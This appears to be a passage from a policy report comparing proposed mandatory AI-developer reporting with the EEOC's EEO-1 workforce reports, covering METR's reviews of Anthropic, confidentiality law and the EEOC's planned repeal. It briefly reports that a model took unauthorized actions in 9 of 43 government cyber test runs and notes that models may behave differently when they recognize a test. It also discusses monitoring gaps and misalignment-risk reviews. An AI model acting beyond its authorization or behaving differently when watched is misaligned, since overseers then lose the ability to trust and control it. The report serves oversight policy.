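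Data from outside the companies would make comparison easier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs when Britain's AI Security Institute tested it. That is 21 percent, with a margin of error from about 11 to 35 percent. Unlike a developer's incident count, this figure comes from a known number of attempts. A government that ran the same test 400 times on each company's best model could compare eight companies quite precisely. It could not assume the same rates in ordinary use, because the institute tested with Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

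A regulator could use these comparisons to decide where to look, even though none of them would prove much in court. Suppose it writes to any developer whose incidents in a quarter reach twice their usual number. A developer that averages four would reach eight by chance in about 5 percent of quarters. With eight such developers, the regulator would send one or two needless letters a year. That is much easier to tolerate than the EEOC's screening, which would have flagged thousands of fair employers. If a developer's true rate tripled to 12, the regulator would catch the change in the first quarter about nine times in ten.

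### Sending in experts

With so few companies, a government could also have specialists examine each one. METR has tried this at Anthropic several times, and its access grew over time.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that much of the case rested on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how poorly people judge the kind of thing the survey asked about. If Anthropic had entered the survey's result on a form, an official would have seen a single number and might never have asked how many people were surveyed.

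Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic maintained, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. An official reading a return of low incident counts would have had no reason to suspect these weaknesses.

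METR had much closer access for the November assessment. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included training compute, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also kept the right to redact, and used it on most of the evidence METR found most informative.

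METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's warning threshold.

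The dispute over that threshold illustrates what a form would miss. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed.

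If the company had only been required to report whether it had passed the threshold, it could truthfully have answered no in August. Requiring the number would have been much more useful, because an official who saw 1.97 would have called the company, though she still would not have learned from the form how unsure the company was. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could attribute the recent progress to a single jump, and that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Requiring scores for internal models, as Charnock and colleagues propose, could make that acceleration visible to officials.

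### What voluntary review leaves out

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was there by invitation and could not insist. If a law had required every developer to report that split each quarter, Anthropic would have had to supply it even at an inconvenient time. This is the clearest advantage of mandatory reporting over voluntary review, and it does not depend on whether the figures can be compared statistically.

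Reviewers who need a company's invitation can also have conflicts of interest. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR disclosed all of this and took no payment, and its findings were unflattering. There is little sign that it was lenient with Anthropic, though a less scrupulous evaluator might have been.

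In-depth reviews are also difficult to compare. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents, which was a different exercise from the eleven-week review at Anthropic. The closest thing to a standard report across companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. It provides only one assessment of each of the four companies. Meta or Google could decline to take part next time, and readers would have no way to fill in the missing result.

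METR's team used about 28 person-weeks, so repeating that work at eight developers twice a year would take nine or ten full-time staff. Finding qualified people would be harder than covering the cost. By October Anthropic had given six METR employees workspace and company equipment in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access.

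The field lacks repeatable tests. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI still has no rigorous science of evaluation. A financial auditor can check a company's books against accounting standards, but METR had to decide for itself what would count as adequate evidence of safety, and another team might have decided differently. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. They count this as a benefit of disclosure, which it is if the improvement lasts. If it doesn't, auditors on an announced visit will see better performance than usual.

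A weakness of the figures companies volunteer is that the company picks the measure. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic's staff reported becoming four times as productive, on average, with an early version of Mythos. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast. The two figures could both be right, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for the chips to finish an experiment. But if a reporting form didn't specify how to measure AI's effect on the speed of research, one company could enter 4 and another 2 even if their situations were the same.

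In September METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A regulator could collect much of this information on forms and give the completed forms to reviewers before they visit a company. If the share of work that people check had fallen by half since the last quarter, the reviewers could ask about the drop on their first morning and test the company's monitors during the same visit.

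## How filed data are kept secret, and what AI developers stand to lose

If a regulator shares an AI developer's reports with outside reviewers, the developer has to rely on both the regulator and the reviewers to keep the contents from its competitors. Employers had a similar worry about the EEO-1, though they had much less to lose, and Congress addressed it in a short clause of Title VII.

### The EEOC's secrecy rule

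Section 709(e), in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, makes it a misdemeanor for any EEOC officer or employee to make filed information public "in any manner whatever," punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or up to a year in prison. The ban ends once a Title VII proceeding involving the information begins, so the EEOC could cite Central Transport's head counts when it sued the company but could not have published them the year before. The Supreme Court added a small exception in *EEOC v. Associated Dry Goods* (1981), ruling that a worker who has filed a charge is not a member of "the public" and can see information from the file on that charge.

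State and local agencies can get the reports of employers in their area if they agree to similar terms. The criminal penalty covers only the EEOC's own staff, so an agency that breaks the agreement risks only losing access to later reports. According to 2020 comments from CCHR, New York City's human rights commission, California's agency had long received every report from the state and used them to set priorities, identify possible discrimination and conduct investigations.

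Everyone else sees the tables described in the EEOC's *Public Use Data File* (2020), which add up workers by place, industry, job category, race and sex. One year's file covers 56,073,774 workers at 281,932 establishments, and even its row for agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting combines 1,442 establishments.

Figures for smaller places need more protection. Suppose a county has 40 Black managers, of whom 25 work in construction, 12 in retail and 3 at the only bank. If the EEOC hid only the bank's figure, readers could find it by subtracting the others from the total. The EEOC therefore has to hide a second figure, such as the one for retail, so that readers learn only that the bank and the shops have 15 Black managers between them. Statisticians call these steps primary and secondary suppression, and the EEOC applies both before it releases any data.

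### The same form without the rule

Federal contractors filed the same form under both Title VII and an executive order, and the Labor Department's contract office had its own authority to collect it. The National Partnership for Women & Families explains that some courts have ruled that Title VII's secrecy rule does not bind that office. But the office had to obey the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to provide records to anyone who asks unless one of nine exemptions applies.

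Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires an agency to keep secret, including the EEOC's copies. The contract office had to rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" that an agency has obtained from someone else.

Chrysler, a federal contractor, sued in the 1970s to stop the government from releasing the company's affirmative action plan and other records about a plant in Delaware, which outsiders had requested. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so a company cannot use them to block a release. A company can still ask a court to stop a release that would violate the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

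For decades, most courts treated business information as confidential under Exemption 4 only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or to make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. The Supreme Court rejected the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper requested the amount each store in the country had received in food stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary. Three justices would have required the government to show some genuine harm.

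An AI developer could easily meet this test for most of the information in a report, since developers seldom publish the size of their models or how they allocate their chips. But the information must also be "commercial", and contractors lost on that point in 2025.

The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organization, asked the Labor Department for contractors' company-wide EEO-1 reports from 2016 to 2020. The department released the reports of contractors that did not object and withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that did. The center sued, and the court used five of the objectors as test cases. One of them, the security company Allied Universal, sells its guards' time, and the department argued that anyone who knew how many guards the company employed could estimate how much time it could sell.

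In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, Judge Johnstone (2025) wrote for the appeals court that this connection was too indirect. For example, the number of hours Allied sells also depends on guards' schedules, which are not on the form. Information is commercial if a company made it to sell, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. The head counts met neither condition. The department was due to start releasing the reports in February 2026, when they would be six to ten years old, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026).

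It is unclear why the department never tried to use Title VII's secrecy rule. JD Supra's *OFCCP Poised to Produce Contractors’ EEO-1 Data Following Losses in Litigation* speculates that the department did not want to admit that the EEOC should have demanded a promise of secrecy before sharing the reports. That seems doubtful, because the clause the article cites requires such a promise only from state and local agencies.

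The 2025 ruling would leave some AI figures open to disclosure under FOIA. Johnstone's list of commercial information includes sales statistics, supply chains, customers' names and product safety records. Tokens sold, chip purchases and incidents involving a public product would probably qualify. The share of training-system changes that an expert reviews looks more like a count of security guards, since it affects the company's sales only indirectly. A developer might argue that this share is a trade secret, but courts in FOIA cases have tended to use that term for formulas and processes. If Congress wants such figures to stay confidential, it should write a secrecy clause into the reporting law, as it did in Title VII, and apply the clause to every agency that gets a copy.

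### Trade secrets as property

A dispute over pesticides established what a government may owe a company for revealing the company's secrets. Monsanto had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its products approved, and producing the data had cost it more than $23 million. Congress later allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to use them in judging competitors' applications.

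In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without paying. Whether disclosing Monsanto's data counted as a taking depended on what secrecy the law guaranteed when the company filed them. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could require compensation. Monsanto had no claim to compensation for later filings, because it knew about the new rules and applied for approval anyway.

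A legislature should therefore decide which figures the regulator may publish, and when, before AI developers file their first returns. If it promised permanent secrecy and later allowed publication, it might have to compensate developers for the returns they had already filed. Clear notice may not always protect the government, though. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists, even though the companies would have known the terms before they filed.

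### How economists got access

The EEOC's published totals are of little use for following individual workplaces over time, so economists have needed access to the reports themselves. Many have gained it through Intergovernmental Personnel Act agreements, which let federal agencies and universities lend each other staff. These agreements probably also help keep the reports secret by bringing the economists under section 709(e), which penalizes disclosure only by the EEOC's officers and employees.

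A researcher's notes posted with *Code and supplementary files for working with EEOC data* describe the practical difficulties of using the data. Access is temporary, and researchers who want to return to the data must request them again. The agency supplies the data in an old file format, and standard conversion software could not read the files covering years before about 1982. The researcher publicly shared their code for cleaning the files, but could not share the data without breaking the agreement and the law.

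When the National Academies studied the EEOC's pay data, they gave the files to a contractor, RTI International. Their *Evaluation of Compensation Data Collected Through the EEO-1 Form* (2023) says RTI kept the files in a secure environment that only approved staff could enter.

In September 2023 the EEOC (2023) announced that the Census Bureau would host its data in a network of secure research centers. In February 2024 Tomaskovic-Devey (2024) told colleagues in *EEOC data release* that the files were available to researchers again after eight years. The files covered private employers from 1966 to 2022 and included company names and street addresses. Approved applicants also had to get Special Sworn Status, which binds outside researchers to the Census Bureau's confidentiality rules.

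### What AI returns would give away

Few employers could have lost much business over an EEO-1 report, and some large companies publish theirs voluntarily. At the EEOC's August hearing, a speaker for the 80-20 Educational Foundation described a chart based on reports that seven leading technology companies had chosen to release. It showed that Asian Americans held almost half of the companies' professional jobs but a much smaller share of management. That could embarrass a company, but it would not help a competitor build a better product.

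An AI developer's return would be worth more to outsiders than an employer's workforce report. The table below gives rough judgments of who would gain most from each kind of information and how long it would stay useful to them.

| Information | Who would gain most | When it loses most of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Rivals | When the model comes out |
| Number of chips and how the company uses them | Rivals and foreign governments | After about a year |
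| Model size and amount of training text | Rivals | After one or two generations of models |
| Locations of data centers | Foreign governments and saboteurs | When the site closes |
| Gaps in monitoring and review | Hackers and disloyal staff | When the company closes the gap |
| Number of incidents | Journalists and rivals' sales staff | Slowly, but it has little technical value |
| How an incident happened | Hackers | When everyone with the same flaw has fixed it |

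A rival could combine entries to estimate what a developer spends to serve its customers. The invented developer in the sample return had 200,000 chips and used 33 percent of their time to serve customers, which comes to about 146 million chip-hours in the quarter. If a chip-hour costs $2, the company spent about $290 million to process 50 trillion tokens, or $5.80 per million. A rival with this figure would know how far it had to cut prices before the developer lost money on every sale. The estimate would go out of date as the developer bought faster chips or released a more efficient model.

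The same return shows that the company trained its largest model on 80 tokens per active parameter. Developers run expensive experiments to find a good ratio, so a rival could save money by copying this one. The ratio would stay useful for longer than the cost estimate, because a training method can still work after the model it produced is out of date.

Foreign governments would probably care more about the share of chip time that goes to internal use. A government could use it to judge how quickly another country's companies were automating their research, and to decide which of them to spy on. It would learn less from the locations of data centers, which stay the same for years, because anyone can find very large buildings in satellite photographs and often in planning records.

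Figures about safeguards are useful to attackers even though they contain no technical detail. In the sample return, the developer had searched 90,000 of its 120,000 cybersecurity test runs for incidents, so a dishonest employee would learn that a quarter had not yet been checked. If experts review 62 percent of changes to training systems, an employee trying to insert malicious code has a 38 percent chance of avoiding expert review, and a higher chance if he knows which changes they skip.

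A leaked incident report is most dangerous when the report is new. A developer with 72 hours to report may have to describe an unfixed weakness in its own systems or in those of an organization that its model entered. Once those affected have fixed the problem, other developers can benefit from reading about it, since they may have made the same mistake. A regulator should therefore keep these reports secret at first and share their lessons soon afterward, whereas it could keep a company's serving costs secret for a year without harming anyone.

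### Why totals cannot hide a few companies

The EEOC informs the public without exposing individual employers mainly by publishing combined data from many of them. Combining data hides less when there are only a few companies. Suppose developers A, B and C used 5, 3 and 2 units of computing last quarter, and the regulator publishes only the total of 10. B can subtract its own 3 and learn that A and C used 7 between them. If B also knows that A used more than C, it can work out that A used between 3.5 and 7.

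B's upper limit for A is too high by exactly the 2 units that C used. With more companies, the same holds for everyone except A and B:

B's upper limit for A − A's true figure = total used by all the other companies

In a national industry, there may be thousands of other companies, so B learns almost nothing. In this example, the only other company is C, and B may already know something about it. If news reports suggest that C used between 1.5 and 2.5 units, B can work out that A used between 4.5 and 5.5.

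Statistical agencies use this reasoning to decide whether a total is safe to publish. Under the p-percent rule, an agency withholds a total if the second-largest company could use it to estimate the largest company's figure to within a set percentage, such as 20 percent. B's upper limit of 7 is 40 percent too high, so the agency could publish the total of 10. But the news reports bring B's estimate to within 10 percent. A regulator applying the rule to AI would have to guess what each developer already knew about the others, and these companies hire one another's staff and buy from the same chip makers.

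Publishing a total every quarter reveals even more. If the total rises from 10 to 14 while B's use stays the same and C is known to be short of money, B can be fairly sure that A has started a large project. The regulator could try to protect A by hiding a second figure, as the EEOC does, but that would leave almost nothing in a table of three companies.

Leaving out names does not help much with incidents either. People who followed the news would have recognized the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face even in a report that named no one. Even saying that nothing happened can be revealing. METR (2026) warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, because listeners can work out the rest by elimination. Similarly, if an official told a reporter that seven of eight developers had no serious incidents and named the seven, the reporter could infer that the eighth had one.

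### Secrecy in the AI laws

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. It can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first seriously consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

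The law has different rules for documents that developers publish. A developer can remove passages to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, and the state can check later whether the removal was justified.

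New York's RAISE Act also lets developers redact what they publish. Under the state's general open-records law, agencies can withhold company information if releasing it would substantially injure the company's competitive position.

Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission and others who apply the law must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as information whose release would interfere with inspections or threaten public security. They must request only strictly necessary data, keep the data secure, and delete the data once they no longer need it for the original purpose. The deletion rule limits what a thief could take, but it could also prevent officials from building a long record. In 2017, Miller could measure the lasting effects of contractor rules only because the EEOC had kept reports from 1978. European officials who want to compare developers over many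 years should state that purpose when they first request the data.

Unlike section 709(e), neither SB 53 nor Article 78 itself makes it a crime for an official to leak a report, though other laws might. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Trade Secrets Act would already cover Commerce Department staff. The bill would also let state attorneys general receive the reports, which would put copies in many offices subject to different records laws. What happened to the Labor Department's copies of the EEO-1 gives AI developers a reason to read that part of the bill carefully.

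### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

No government required METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, so the two organizations had to agree on their own secrecy rules. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It did not change METR's main conclusions about risk, but it removed much of the strongest evidence, explaining that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

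METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Anthropic's reason for redacting its data could serve the public as well as the company. If the data showed which research methods were working, publishing the data could help every developer move faster, including careless ones, and would also help competitors catch up with Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell which concern led to a particular redaction, because either one would lead the company to remove the same passages.

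Earlier reviews lost less to secrecy. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, it worked from a version with five passages that the public could not see. METR also wrote that, beyond the redactions noted in its report, none of the four companies in its pilot study had withheld anything important to the study's conclusions. The November assessment covered how fast Anthropic's research was going, which is much closer to what a rival would want to know.

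A reporting law would let the developer withhold this evidence from the public but not from the regulator. This is a strong reason to prefer confidential filing to voluntary publication. A company that has to publish everything it reports will resist reporting anything valuable.

### Delay, ranges and locked rooms

Since these figures lose value at different speeds, a regulator could publish them after different delays. Charnock and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that developers tell auditors and regulators immediately how their internal models relate to their public ones, and tell the public a little later. A one-year delay might be enough for figures on total computing. A delay of six to ten years, as with the contractors' EEO-1 reports, would be far too long for AI, because the models would be obsolete by then. Delay also doesn't protect information that stays dangerous, such as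 a weakness that nobody has fixed.

The regulator could also publish ranges, such as "between 10^26 and 10^27 operations", while keeping exact figures for its own checks. Wide ranges reveal little about costs. But a developer's move from one range to the next reveals that it has just crossed the boundary, so a regulator should avoid updating the ranges too often. Charnock and colleagues would let developers publish broad or normalized summaries of how they divide their computing. An index that starts at 100 would show whether internal use was growing without showing how large it was, though anyone who learned the true figure for one quarter could calculate the others.

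Outside researchers could study the exact returns in secure rooms like the Census Bureau's, where the bureau checks that results can't be used to identify a company before researchers take them out. Researchers can publish an average across 280,000 workplaces without identifying any of them, but almost any detailed result about eight developers would identify at least one, so researchers might be able to publish only broad conclusions. Many of the people qualified to do the work also have worked for the companies or may do so in future, and a regulator would have to choose between strict rules on conflicts of interest and a reasonable supply of experts.

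METR's precautions are an example of careful handling. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. New employees practice answering awkward questions, and the organization keeps a log of slips and near misses.

METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models. In May, attackers had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A regulator holding reports from every frontier developer would be a more tempting target, and governments have a poor record of protecting valuable files. In 2015, the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken records from background checks on 21.5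 million people.

Criminal penalties would deter most officials from disclosing filed data to a reporter or a future employer, which is reason enough to copy section 709(e). The penalties should also cover contractors, state officials and visiting researchers. They would do little against foreign hackers, and the best protection against theft is to collect less data. For example, a regulator can ask what proportion of test runs a company searched without asking for the design of its monitoring system.

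For the most sensitive records, a developer could keep the file and send the regulator only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing a single digit in the file would produce a different string, so an inspector who read the file later could tell whether the company had altered it. The company would first have to add a long random number to the file, because otherwise someone who stole the hash of a short form could try every plausible set of answers until one matched. The method would preserve one advantage of the EEO-1, that a company commits to its figures before it knows how anyone will use them. But officials could not screen the data without the file, so the method suits supporting records better than the main return.

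### Who checks the regulator

This secrecy would also protect the regulator from scrutiny. If a developer's experts reviewed 62 percent of changes one quarter and 20 percent the next, and the officials who received the reports did nothing, the public would never find out. Amalea Smirniotopoulos of the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, told the EEOC in August that hiding workforce data would make it harder for Congress and the public to hold the agency accountable. She was objecting to the end of the collection, but individual reports have always been confidential, which has made it hard to tell how well the EEOC used them.

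Researchers who can see confidential filings provide some check on the regulator. Because Leonard had data on individual workplaces, he could show that the Labor Department had failed to aim its reviews at the most extreme employers. But an agency that controls access can turn critics away, and the EEOC closed its files to researchers for eight years even though the secrecy law had not changed. An AI reporting law should give qualified researchers a right to apply for access, set a deadline for the regulator's answer and let someone other than the regulator hear appeals.

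The regulator could also publish facts about its own work that reveal no trade secrets. These might include how many returns arrived late, how many led officials to ask questions, how long companies took to answer and how many inspections followed. A legislative committee or an inspector general could read the returns and check whether officials had missed anything obvious.

Someone outside both the company and the agency should be able to compare what the public sees with what the regulator sees. METR could do this for Anthropic's August report because it had read both versions. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have described the speed-up more informatively than "less than two", and it could say so without publishing the underlying evidence.

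## Why the employer reports may end, and what makes such a duty last

Outsiders can check how a regulator uses its reports only while the regulator still collects them. The EEOC dropped one part of the EEO-1 in 2020, after collecting two years of data for it, and in July 2026 it proposed to drop the rest.

### The pay data

In 2016 the EEOC decided to add pay to the form. Employers would divide the workers in each of the 140 cells among 12 pay bands, the highest starting at $208,000 a year, and report the total hours worked in each band. They would have to fill in 1,680 head counts and as many totals of hours. The new form could show that most of the women among a bank's professionals were in the lower pay bands, even if the old form showed as many women as men.

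The White House budget office approved the plan in September 2016. In August 2017, under a new president, it suspended its approval before any employer had filed. The National Women's Law Center and a Latino labor group sued. In 2019 a federal judge in Washington restored the collection because the government had not given a reasoned explanation for halting it, according to Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers. The judge also ordered the EEOC to collect pay data for 2017 and 2018.

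The victory did not last. In March 2020 the EEOC asked the budget office to renew only the head counts, because it had decided that the "practical utility" of the pay data did not justify the burden. The judge could make the government finish a collection it had already approved, but an approval lasts three years at most, and no law required the EEOC to ask for another.

An independent evaluation came too late to affect that decision. In 2022 a National Academies panel criticized the broad pay bands and job categories and recommended that the EEOC eventually collect pay for individual workers. But Tomaskovic-Devey, who sat on the panel, told the EEOC's August 2026 hearing that the panel had found the EEO-1 data useful and thought the agency could collect them at lower cost to employers. A legislature that tries out a new AI report could avoid this mistake by requiring an independent evaluation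 before anyone can drop the report.

### The arguments for ending the reports

The EEOC's July 2026 proposal would abolish all six of the agency's reports, including those for unions, schools, and state and local governments. The commission's two Republicans, chair Andrea Lucas and Brittany Panuccio, voted for it, and its only Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, voted against it. The other two seats were empty.

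At the August hearing, 15 of the 22 speakers opposed the proposal and six supported it. Michael Eastman's employers' association took no position because its members disagreed.

The EEOC's most ambitious argument is constitutional. When the government classifies people by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny," which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to classify no more than it needs to. The EEOC argues that its own reporting requirement fails this test by making employers sort their workers into crude racial categories, especially since employers may have to guess the race of workers who decline to state it. Kenneth Marcus of the Brandeis Center, a Jewish civil rights organization, supported the proposal and reminded the commissioners that governments had used census records and population registries to find and persecute Jews. He added that such data had also protected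 vulnerable groups in some circumstances.

Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel from 2023 until January 2025, replied that strict scrutiny applies only when the government hands out benefits or burdens by race, which counting people does not do. The EEOC acknowledges that a federal court in 2000 rejected a challenge to the census's race questions, but says the EEO-1 is different because its categories amount to a system of choosing "winners and losers". This distinction is weak, since nobody gains or loses a job by being counted. Several speakers pointed out that the Education Department was expanding its own collection of racial data from colleges. Still, the Supreme Court has become stricter about racial classifications since 2000, so the EEOC might win.

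The agency also worries that employers will hire or promote by race to improve their numbers. Lucas said the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination" (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The EEOC cites a 2024 ruling that a jury could reasonably have found that a hospital company fired a white male executive because of his race or sex during a diversity drive. But the agency does not connect that drive, or any other example, to the EEO-1.

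Eastman described a company whose promotion figures helped it discover the offense that the EEOC fears such figures encourage. While reviewing the figures, the company noticed an unusual pattern and found that some managers believed they could take race or sex into account. It corrected them and retrained the people who made the decisions. This is one anecdote, however, about an unnamed company.

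The third argument is that the EEOC should not collect data from employers it does not suspect of wrongdoing. Each year, many employers face no charge to which their report could be relevant, and the agency can demand records from those it investigates. Rachel Morrison, a former EEOC attorney, told the hearing that the reports were "frankly not used" in enforcement. She noted that the agency also enforces the bans on religious and pregnancy discrimination without ever having asked employers to count Catholics or pregnant women.

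Morrison is right that an agency can enforce a law without a census. But her claim that the reports go unused conflicts with the California supermarket case, which began with an EEO-1 report, and with Gilbride's account that investigators use the reports to judge how widespread a problem might be. Rachel Lee of Stand with Asian Americans objected that "a targeted request presupposes a target". She said Asian workers file charges at rates well below their share of the workforce, partly because of language barriers, immigration status and fear of retaliation. Nathan's interviewees had described a similar reluctance to complain in the 1960s.

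The last argument is cost. Employers spend an estimated $273 million a year on the EEO-1, and the EEOC paid contractors more than $18 million over five years to collect its various reports. The agency calculates that the EEO-1's contractors would take up about 6 percent of its 2027 budget for "Other Program Support." But that category is only 13 percent of the agency's budget, so the contractors would cost less than 1 percent of the total.

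Bendick, speaking for himself and more than 60 other scholars, objected that the EEOC had overestimated the savings, because employers would still have to compile many of the same figures for investigators and the EEOC would have to spend time requesting them. Fortney, whose association represents some of the largest employers, wanted the agency to update the form instead of abolishing it.

Some companies would probably keep publishing their figures, but those figures would give too favorable a picture. Meredith Benton of the research firm Whistle Stop Capital had management data for 1,090 companies. Of these, 637 had never published their reports, and she had their figures only because the Labor Department released them under the Freedom of Information Act. By her measure of diversity, those 637 averaged 19.3 percent diverse managers, compared with 23.8 percent at the companies that had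 volunteered their reports. A government that relied on AI developers to volunteer their figures should expect a similar bias.

### A duty to file with nowhere to send the form

The White House finished reviewing the proposal on June 9, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Rescission of Data Collection Leaves White House Review* (2026). The public could comment until August 24, and the EEOC had received 1,483 comments by August 12. The EEOC had not issued a final rule when the comment period closed, so the existing rule was still in force.

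But the collection had already stopped in practice. The EEOC did not open its filing website in May 2026 as employers had expected, according to the law firm Littler. The site was still closed in July, although employers still had a legal duty to file. That month, Cozen O'Connor's *Is This the End?* (2026) advised them to keep preparing their reports for 2025.

The EEOC's paperwork clearance covered only the data for 2022 through 2024 and was also due to expire on November 30, 2026. Lee told the hearing that the White House had approved the collection through 2029, but she was probably thinking of a different approval. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, explains that the White House had extended clearance until June 2029 for records of how employers select workers, which are separate from the EEO-1.

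Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government generally cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a current clearance. The EEOC could therefore end the reports without finishing its new rule, by leaving the website closed and not seeking another clearance. It has let other reports lapse without repealing the rules that require them. It has not collected the apprenticeship form since 1981, or the form for colleges since 1993, when the Education Department began collecting the same data. Under President Biden, it skipped the 2024 reports from unions and schools to save money.

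Littler and DirectEmployers (2026) both point out, citing the fight over pay data, that someone could sue to force the EEOC to collect the 2025 reports. A final rule could also be challenged, and The Employer Handbook's *The EEOC Just Broke Ground on EEO-1’s Funeral* considers it a plausible target because it would rest on an aggressive constitutional theory. Congress could overturn the rule through a special procedure under the Congressional Review Act, but the president could veto the resolution.

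A later commission might find it hard to fill the gap. The EEOC's rules generally require private employers to keep personnel records for only a year, so some may no longer be able to reconstruct their late-2025 workforce. An AI developer might have even more trouble reconstructing how it used a model it has since retired.

### State reports as a backup

California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey and New York City have their own reporting duties, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, and Colorado's takes effect in 2027. The Employer Handbook advises employers to assume that the federal proposal leaves the state duties unchanged.

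That is safe advice for employers, but some of these duties depend on the federal report. California created its own pay report in September 2020, six months after the EEOC gave up on the federal one, and can keep collecting it whatever the EEOC does. But Massachusetts and Illinois ask large employers for a copy of their federal report. If the federal form disappears, those states may have to write a replacement.

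The FRONTIER Act would override the state AI laws, removing even this incomplete backup. A single federal office would then decide whether anyone collected the developers' reports.

### Reports from developers nobody suspects

AI reports would count chips, tokens and break-ins, so the argument about racial classification does not apply to them. The objection to collecting data without suspicion of wrongdoing still applies, and a developer could base it on the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as individuals from unreasonable searches.

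The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), after the Federal Trade Commission ordered salt producers to file reports on how they were complying with a court decree. The Court held that an agency can demand such reports, even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", if it has the legal authority, its request is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. A quarterly report on computing power would easily meet this standard if a statute authorized it.

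In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before being punished. This suggests that an AI law should let a developer challenge a request before it can be fined.

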